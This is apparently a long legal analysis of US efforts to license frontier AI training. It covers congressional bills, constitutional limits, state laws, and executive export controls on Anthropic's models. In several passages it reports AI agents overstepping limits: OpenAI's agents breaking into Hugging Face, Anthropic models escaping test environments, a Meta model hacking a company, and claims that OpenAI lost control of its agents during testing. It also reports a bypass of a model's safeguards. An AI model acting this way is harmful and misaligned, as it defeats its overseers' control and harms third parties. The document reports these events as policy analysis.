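| Status in December 2026 | Expired | Referred to committee, not enacted | Referred to two committees, not enacted | Not enacted | Referred to committees in both houses, not enacted |

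The bills also differ in how they would handle cheaper training. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so efficient models like DeepSeek's R1 and their successors would stay outside the law however capable they became. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let the department adjust the threshold every year. That would keep the law current, but it would also let one official decide how many companies need permission.

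### Why the sponsors want more control

The sponsors of S. 5616 worried mainly about misuse. The bill's findings cite the danger that terrorists or hostile states could use advanced models to develop weapons, and testimony from 2023 that the government might lack the authority to respond. By 2026, sponsors were more worried about losing control of the models. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents that Sanders's office gave as reasons: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organizations, and a Meta model hacked another company.

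All of these incidents happened while companies were testing their models, so a check at release, as in S. 5616 or the Senate draft, could not have prevented them. They are good evidence for controls that start earlier and cover testing as well as training, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban. Anthropic's models reached the internet from third-party evaluators' test environments, and Meta's model got its access through a misconfigured test. A containment rule with inspections would address such failures more directly.

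Sanders's office also complained that the companies had promised to pause if their models became too dangerous, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. This was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had paused a major training run in August, and Anthropic has since postponed its next one. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The Los Angeles Times quotes two AI company employees who support the ban, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself.

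Other members of Congress responded to the same events with a more modest bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would give the government power to intervene afterwards.

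### China, lost benefits and large firms

Critics warn that slowing American AI development would make the country less competitive, The Standard reports. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Trump administration treats AI as part of a strategic competition with China and relies on voluntary commitments instead of binding safety rules. An executive order by President Trump rules out mandatory licensing before release.

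How much this matters depends on the delay. A developer can plan for a review of fixed length and do other work while it runs, but not for a pause that lasts until a new department is fully staffed, because its length would depend on how quickly the president nominated people and the Senate confirmed them. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and export controls to hold other countries back, but their pause would begin before any such agreement existed, so Chinese laboratories could keep training in the meantime.

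The argument about China applies differently to security rules. If a Chinese intelligence service can copy the weights of an American model, training that model quickly also helps China. A license that required better protection might delay training by a few weeks but preserve a longer lead. The sponsors of S. 5616 seem to have reasoned this way, since their bill combined cybersecurity standards with the aim of keeping an advantage over foreign adversaries.

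Delay also postpones a model's benefits, and officials may give this too little weight. The public can blame an official for approving a model that causes a disaster, but few people will ever learn what a blocked model might have achieved. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection by having auditors weigh expected benefits against catastrophic risk. Under S. 5616, officials would have asked only whether the developer had sufficiently reduced the risks. That is easier to judge, but a model's usefulness would not have counted in its favor.

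Regulation could protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. S. 5616 stated that its requirements should not bar new entrants, but it based developers' duties on computation, regardless of company size. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers address the problem better, although they leave a gap for a rich laboratory without revenue. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably protect the leading companies most during its pause. They could apparently keep selling models they had already released, while a newcomer could neither train a competing model nor release one it had just finished.

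### After the November elections

The day after Democrats won the November 3 election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, said a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1", The Standard reports. Lieu blamed Republicans for letting the industry "run wild". Wilkins describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as gaining support but says it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will back it.

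The election results are weak evidence that voters want such a ban. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures passed with restrictions on data centers, but those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The votes therefore don't necessarily reflect views on AI training.

The pending bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require Republican votes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no prominent Republican sponsor. But Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, and two other Republicans joined him, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from his office.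 Audits and emergency orders therefore look more likely to become law than a license to train, at least until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

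## What Congress and the states may enact

Congress can legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists, so a federal license to train frontier AI must rest on one of them. The obvious candidate is the commerce power, which lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". States do not need a listed power because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, which they already use to license doctors, builders and barbers.

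### The argument for federal power

The argument is that training a frontier model is economic activity, and that frontier runs, taken together, substantially affect trade between the states. Congress may regulate even local economic activity that has such an effect in the aggregate, including by forbidding it without a license.

The first two premises are easy to defend for a commercial developer, which buys chips and electricity on an enormous scale and sells access to the models it trains. The third comes from *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which an Ohio farmer grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and fed much of it to his own animals. His surplus made no difference to the national price, but the Supreme Court considered the combined effect of many farmers doing the same. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it applied this reasoning to marijuana that patients in California used at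 home, legally under state law. The fourth premise is the oldest. Congress was licensing ships for the coastal trade by 1793, and in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824) the holder of such a license defeated a steamboat monopoly that New York had granted.

The main obstacle is *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that violent crime is expensive and that frightened pupils grow up to be less productive workers. The Court replied that this reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. Defending training licenses by citing the damage an AI disaster would do to the economy comes very close to the argument that lost. It is safer to argue that training is itself an economic activity. Congress may then regulate it for safety, just as it banned racial discrimination in hotels in 1964 mainly because discrimination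 was wrong.

A majority of the justices added another limit in 2012, when they concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. A licensing requirement does not force anyone to train a model, so this limit seems irrelevant.

### A university run, and a run in one state

A university that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, publishes the results and sells nothing would probably still fall within Congress's commerce power. The Court held in 1997 that a nonprofit summer camp was engaged in interstate commerce, and the university would have to buy or rent a vast amount of computing power. Its model could also replace one that people would otherwise pay for, as Filburn's wheat replaced wheat he would have bought. Congress can hold a state university to the rules that bind private developers, but it could not order state officials to process the applications.

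After *Raich*, Congress could probably require a license even if a Texas company trained a model in Texas, on power from the state's largely separate grid, for its Texan staff. Exempting local runs would leave a gap in the federal scheme, because weights can leave the state in minutes and any developer could claim that its own would stay there.

The stronger challenge in both cases is that training is research, not commerce. A court might take that argument seriously if a statute covered small academic experiments, but it seems weak for training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Congress could weaken it further by covering only runs that use chips or computing services from interstate commerce. It amended the school gun law this way after *Lopez*, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version.

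### How much Congress can leave to officials

A compute threshold becomes outdated quickly, so Congress would want an agency to update it. The Constitution forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power, but courts let agencies fill in a statute's details if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle." To meet that test, Congress must make clear what policy the agency is to pursue and where its authority ends.

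The latest test came in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much they pay and which services qualify. The statute describes the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the commission sets as technology advances. Opponents said this let the commission redefine its own job. The Court disagreed, six to three, reasoning that the commission could fund different services over time but that each had to be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

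The Court contrasted this with the only two statutes it has ever struck down for giving too little guidance, both in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain petroleum products, with no standard for when or why to do so. The other let him approve codes of fair competition for trades across the whole country, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

Suppose a statute required a license to train "advanced" AI and said only that the commerce secretary shall define "advanced" from time to time. It would look troublingly similar to the petroleum law. A court might uphold it by inferring limits from its stated purposes, but its drafters would be foolish to count on that. If the statute instead directed the secretary to cover models that could materially help someone build a biological weapon or could evade shutdown, and to revise the definition as testing improves,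 it would probably survive, because the secretary would be applying fixed criteria to changing technology.

The drafters would also have to say whether a compute threshold should rise over time, to keep the number of applicants small, or fall, to keep covering the same capabilities. A statute that let officials raise or lower the threshold for either reason would leave the main policy choice to them.

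Delegating licensing power to an agency is less safe than the Court's record suggests, for three reasons. First, the Court repeated in *Consumers' Research* that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy, a point Justice Kavanaugh stressed in his concurrence, as the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, notes. Second, the Court left open whether other parts of the statute in that case, on "advanced" and "additional" services, give enough guidance. Third, violating the licensing rules might carry prison terms. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court upheld the attorney general's power to outlaw new drugs temporarily to avert an imminent hazard to public safety, but it did not decide whether Congress must set tighter standards for criminal rules than for others.

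Congress must be even more careful when it gives power to private bodies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. Four years later it upheld one that only let producers make proposals, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. An industry standards body or a hired auditor could therefore recommend that officials grant a training license, but should not make the final decision. The officials need not act every time. The telephone carriers' contribution rate takes effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days, and the Court accepted this because the commission reviews the figures and can change them.

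Even under a lawful delegation, rulemaking may be too slow. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for review of the final version. Together, these steps could take 240 days, not including drafting, which is nearly three times as long as the 87-day run in the earlier example. Congress can waive these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should at least waive the White House review. Waiving public comment would make mistakes harder to catch, though, because comments are how an agency with little expertise learns that its new threshold makes no sense.

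### What a state may do on its own

A state could require a license to train frontier AI within its borders without any special grant of power. Unless Congress legislates on the subject, the main legal risk is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges have inferred from the Commerce Clause. It bars states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states, and sometimes from burdening interstate trade too heavily.

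The leading case on state laws that affect commerce elsewhere is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California, which imports almost all of its pork, banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. The producers asked the Supreme Court for a rule against almost any state law that in practice controls commerce in other states. All nine justices refused. The law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, and nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's border.

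A training license that applied equally to every developer would start from a strong position under this ruling. A state could easily lose that advantage by approving local laboratories faster, or by requiring licensed runs to use data centers inside the state so that its inspectors can reach them. The data center requirement resembles an Arizona order that the Court struck down in 1970, which required growers to pack their cantaloupes in Arizona even when packing them elsewhere was more efficient.

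A court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this argument too, but the justices split over the reasons, and several would have let the claim go forward. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Denning (2023) therefore argues that the wider doctrine still applies. A license that delayed a national product for months would be a heavier burden than a requirement for larger pigpens. Its benefits would also be hard to count under this test, because most of the people it protected from a catastrophe would live in other states.

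### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

No state has required a license to train frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

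New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar publication duties but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also requires outside audits.

These laws impose duties and sanctions, but none requires a company to get permission before training. The states therefore have no permission to refuse or revoke. A company in California or Illinois can use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without an official approving its plans. California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework and doesn't need the state to approve it. Training can continue even if an auditor reports that the company's precautions are poor.

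California came closer to licensing in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training began, to have a safety plan, protection for the weights and a way to shut the model down. Even that bill did not require approval for a training run, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Utah's HB 286, a more modest bill on disclosure, died in the state senate this year after a White House office called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

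### Attempts to displace state law

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a whole subject. The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium, failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act alone. His executive order of December 11, 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order does not itself override state statutes, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is already invalid. After the pork case, showing that the law affects companies elsewhere is not enough. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement that would treat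 some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado, which faced suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled. The threat of litigation may therefore have worked, even though the legal theory behind it is untested.

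Under the House discussion draft of June 2026, a federal statute would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left alone laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A state license to train specifically regulates development, so the draft would have blocked it. The draft would also have "federalized" the three frontier laws while letting state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

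The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Read literally, that would block further laws like SB 53 but might allow a license whose conditions concerned only containment and the security of weights. I doubt the drafters meant this.

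On November 19 Representative Trahan proposed to reverse the approach through "floor preemption", under which the federal law would displace only less protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Obernolte, had not signed on by the end of the month. As of early December, no federal statute displaces the state frontier laws.

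Industry wants a single set of national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel at which Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade group, warned that inconsistent duties fall hardest on small firms. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's complaint is fairly weak against disclosure laws as similar as California's and New York's, since a company can publish much the same document for both. It would be much stronger against licenses, because a training run that needed approval from several states could not begin until the last of them approved it.

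### Licensing runs on another state's chips

If California required a license anyway, many of the training runs it wanted to regulate would take place elsewhere, because developers often build large data centers where land and power are cheap.

California could require a license to direct a training run from San Francisco, even if the chips are in Texas, because the engineers directing it are acting in California. The company could respond by moving the team before its next run, which would be inconvenient but easier than moving 100,000 chips.

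*Ross*, the pork case, suggests that California could also forbid companies to sell its residents access to any model trained without certain safeguards, wherever the training took place. A developer can't secure a training run after it has finished, so one that wanted Californian customers would have to comply from the start. A developer could instead ignore the rule and block Californian users, since online services can estimate where their users are. *Ross* was not an internet case, but *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the case's reasoning matters a good deal for state internet rules.

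California would have a much weaker case, and would probably lose, if it demanded a license from a company with no staff, chips or customers in the state. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state, though it did not fully explain what is wrong with such laws. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy discusses whether they are unconstitutional and, if so, why.

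California's inspectors also have no right to enter a data center in Texas. The state could make access a condition of selling to Californians, but that condition would not affect a laboratory that trained a model in Texas solely for its own staff there. Only Texas or Congress could make that laboratory apply for a license.

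## What the executive can do without a new statute

A president who wants to license AI training needs authority from the Constitution or a statute, and no current statute mentions such a license. But older laws give him power over things developers need, such as chips, foreign customers and federal contracts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these laws to restrict Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company shut both off for all its customers.

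*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, surveys the executive's existing powers and deliberately includes some far-fetched ones. Even so, its short answer to whether they could support a full licensing regime is "no".

### Reports and chips

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs, and has since widened its definition of "national defense" to cover many other emergencies. The act lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of adversarial tests. Trump revoked Biden's order, but another president could restore the reporting requirement, which would make developers notify the government without needing a license to train.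 The memorandum argues that the legal objections to the requirement were weak, though it concedes that earlier surveys under the act covered an industry at a single point in time and did not demand reports indefinitely.

Another part of the act comes closer to a license because it lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Officials could in theory control training itself by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met safety requirements, or by ordering the others to put different work first. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic officials used the act to get more masks and ventilators made, not to prevent production. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them (the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025), so they are a poor foundation for a permanent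 licensing office.

The act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defense, with the president's approval, and gives them a legal defense against antitrust suits. This gentler use of the act may suit the companies better, and a company that disliked the terms could refuse to sign. The memorandum's examples include an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs.

### Foreign customers and foreign staff

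Export control law requires a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before certain goods, software and technology go abroad. The bureau can impose the requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it did in August 2022 to stop Nvidia selling certain chips to China and Russia without a license. "Export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, so the bureau could require a license before a laboratory's foreign engineers worked with its model weights.

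This would make some training runs hard to staff, but it would not make training illegal. A company that employed only citizens and permanent residents could train a model in Texas without exporting anything. The rules also generally exempt software that its owner has published for anyone to use and redistribute.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to an emergency that comes largely from abroad. He can act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", but only on transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Officials could use the act to make foreign companies pass a safety review before renting American chips for a training run. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a milder rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers whose transactions could lead to a model useful for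 hacking. An American company training on its own chips would be much harder to regulate under the act. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

### Contracts and consumer protection

The president can put safety conditions in federal contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. Courts apply this test leniently, so according to the memorandum, they would probably uphold AI safety conditions. A clause could require contractors to follow set practices whenever they train frontier models, even in their private work. Companies could avoid the requirement by giving up federal business. The president has less authority over grants, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

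To close that gap, the memorandum suggests forbidding contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. It calls this novel and aggressive but concludes that it would probably hold up in court. In February and March 2026, the government used similar leverage against a single company, Anthropic. Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government later produced its evidence for these decisions in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and the federal district court in Northern California called the record "slim". A safety clause that applied equally to every contractor would be easier to defend than a ban on one named firm, but officials would still have to show a judge why they needed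 it.

The Federal Trade Commission can sue over "unfair" practices, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In lawsuits over poor data security, it has obtained settlements that require better practices and outside audits. It has also made some companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. A settlement could impose many of the duties of a license on a careless AI developer. However, the commission would have to proceed company by company, and it would struggle to show that a model injured consumers if the laboratory kept it to itself.

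### The major questions doctrine

If the commerce secretary issued a regulation under the Defense Production Act that forbade anyone to use enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations without a license, he could argue that it "allocates facilities" for national defense. The statute's wording might just about allow that reading.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the EPA force a nationwide move away from coal. A year later, it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of loans.

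Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, and point out that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that existing agency powers can't support licensing. Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of its statute since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to interpret such laws for themselves.

The regulation would probably fail in court. The doctrine concerns what is at stake, and the regulation would let the government decide whether the leading AI companies could build their next products. The government could reply that only a handful of companies would be affected, but the doctrine does not depend on how many companies have to apply. A court would also notice that no president had found this power in the act in more than seventy years.

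Declaring an emergency would probably not let the president require a training license without a new statute. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six US Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Roberts's view of emergency statutes therefore lacked a majority, but a training license would be hard to justify under either approach, since the act does not mention what Americans build at home.

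After the ruling, a license to give foreigners access to a model would have better prospects than a license to train one. The act expressly mentions licenses but never mentions tariffs, and the Court treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions with foreigners as normal uses of it. Roberts also refused to relax the doctrine for foreign affairs because only Congress can impose tariffs in peacetime, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

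### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In May several large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an AI executive order in late May and that Trump signed a nearly identical one on June 2.

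The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, nothing in that section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

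Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required the company to get a license before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with hacking tasks blocked), or giving any "foreign person" access to them anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

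The letter probably did not violate the order, although it seems to contradict it. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

Lutnick relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds weaknesses in both the legal theory and the scope. Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet and never received the weights, and the bureau had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A pending bill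 would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that Congress doesn't think the bureau has that power now.

A regulation about certain countries' spies is also an odd basis for a ban on every foreigner, as noted in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. According to the essay, Anthropic might have a defense under the exemption for widely disseminated software. That defense looks doubtful, since people could query Fable but not download it or pass it on. The letter's scope is a better objection. According to Just Security, a legal website, such letters usually concern specific foreign parties, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

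### What the government said

The government cited national security but did not explain in its letter why the restrictions were necessary, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials acted after a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to another report, from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic says officials never raised this.

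Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence. But a plausible danger from a few governments does not explain a ban on a Canadian customer. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in July that there had been no interagency review of the controls and that none was required. He may be right that none was required, but one department still made the decision on evidence that no outsider, and perhaps no other agency, had examined.

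Lutnick eased the controls on June 26 by allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes the company's claim that the directive went beyond both the export control statute and the emergency powers act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes how Legion dropped the suit once access returned. The next challenger will face the same risk that officials withdraw a restriction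 before a judge can rule. Because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge agencies, the challenger will also have to argue that officials exceeded their powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this was licensing

On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

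The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public. Every other developer could see from the export controls what might happen if it refused. The think tank warns that because the framework is secret, officials could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company while its competitor goes ahead.

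The argument that the executive imposed licensing is strongest for Anthropic. From June 12 to June 30, it needed a license to give foreigners access to Fable, under threat of punishment. But the requirement covered only two named models, and nobody published criteria for meeting it. No general prohibition applied to the rest of the industry. OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 without approval, although it might have received a letter like Anthropic's that evening. OpenAI's position can fairly be called de facto licensing, and it left the company with no formal refusal to appeal.

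The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic took a similar position in its June 12 statement, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

All of these steps governed the release of models, not their training. Anthropic could have begun a training run on June 13 without asking anyone, as long as it kept Mythos and Fable away from its foreign staff. Under the June order, developers may ask the government to assess models still under development, but they can continue training without waiting for an answer. The episode is good evidence that a president can delay a launch by using old statutes aggressively, but much weaker evidence that he can stop a training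 run.

### When a request becomes a threat

Officials often ask companies for favors, and companies may agree because they think the request is sensible. A request becomes a legal problem when officials coerce the company. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission could not punish anyone, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

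The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices let the claim go ahead. An official may criticize a group and urge others to shun it, but may not threaten them with government action to suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned any consequences.

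The evidence of coercion in OpenAI's case is mixed. The government had shown two weeks earlier that it was willing to cut off a competitor's models, and Altman's message suggests that OpenAI was acting reluctantly. But there is no public record of an official mentioning consequences. OpenAI also had its own reasons to start cautiously with a model whose abilities worried the government, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step toward broader access. A judge would want to see the messages between OpenAI and the government before finding coercion.

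Even with proof of a threat, OpenAI could rely on these cases only if releasing a model counts as speech. Otherwise, the company would have to show that officials exceeded their powers, and the dispute would return to the question Legion never got answered, whether export control law lets the department restrict remote access. If it does, warning a company that the department might do so looks much like ordinary bargaining. Otherwise, officials were using an unlawful threat to obtain something they could not order.

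A threat aimed at training would be easier to condemn. Suppose an official asked a laboratory to postpone its next training run and added that its existing models might otherwise need export licenses again. The official would be using a power over foreign access to obtain a delay that Congress never authorized, much as the New York regulator allegedly used insurance violations to influence whom insurers did business with. A laboratory with valuable government contracts might still comply without objecting, and then no court would review the threat.

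The accord that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026 is closer to voluntary than compulsory. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. Some signatories had already asked for a slower pace that month, and the companies made their promises in public, whereas OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 in private talks. But the government had banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic in March and restricted its models in June, so Anthropic had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The clearest test of whether the accord is voluntary will come when a company withdraws or ignores its auditor. If that company then loses federal contracts or receives an export control letter on a thin pretext, the other five will have good reason to treat their own promises as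 compulsory.

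## Legal theories for attaching conditions, and their limits

Without a statute, officials must bargain with AI companies or threaten them to get them to accept safety duties. A clear licensing statute would let officials impose duties openly, but a court could still strike down a particular condition, such as a duty to give the government a copy of every model. Lawyers defend such conditions on four grounds: the danger of the activity, the state's power to ban it, a bargain with the applicant, and the public privileges that companies enjoy. The danger provides most of the justification, and the other three grounds are weak without it.

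### Danger and precautions

The hazard theory has three premises. First, training above the threshold exposes outsiders to serious danger. Second, the state may forbid people to endanger others before anyone is hurt. Third, a developer who takes adequate precautions removes most of the danger that justified the prohibition, so the state may let that developer go ahead. A city applies the same theory when it forbids anyone to store dynamite until an inspector has checked the warehouse.

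American courts accepted this reasoning long ago and ask little of the state. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who kept practicing after the state board of health rejected his diploma. The state could demand proof of skill because patients can't easily judge a doctor. But the requirements had to suit the occupation, and applicants had to be able to meet them by reasonable study or effort. The theory itself also justifies only conditions that reduce the danger.

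State attorneys general already argue this way about AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, fifteen of them told the company to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and alleges that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up its profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California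 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

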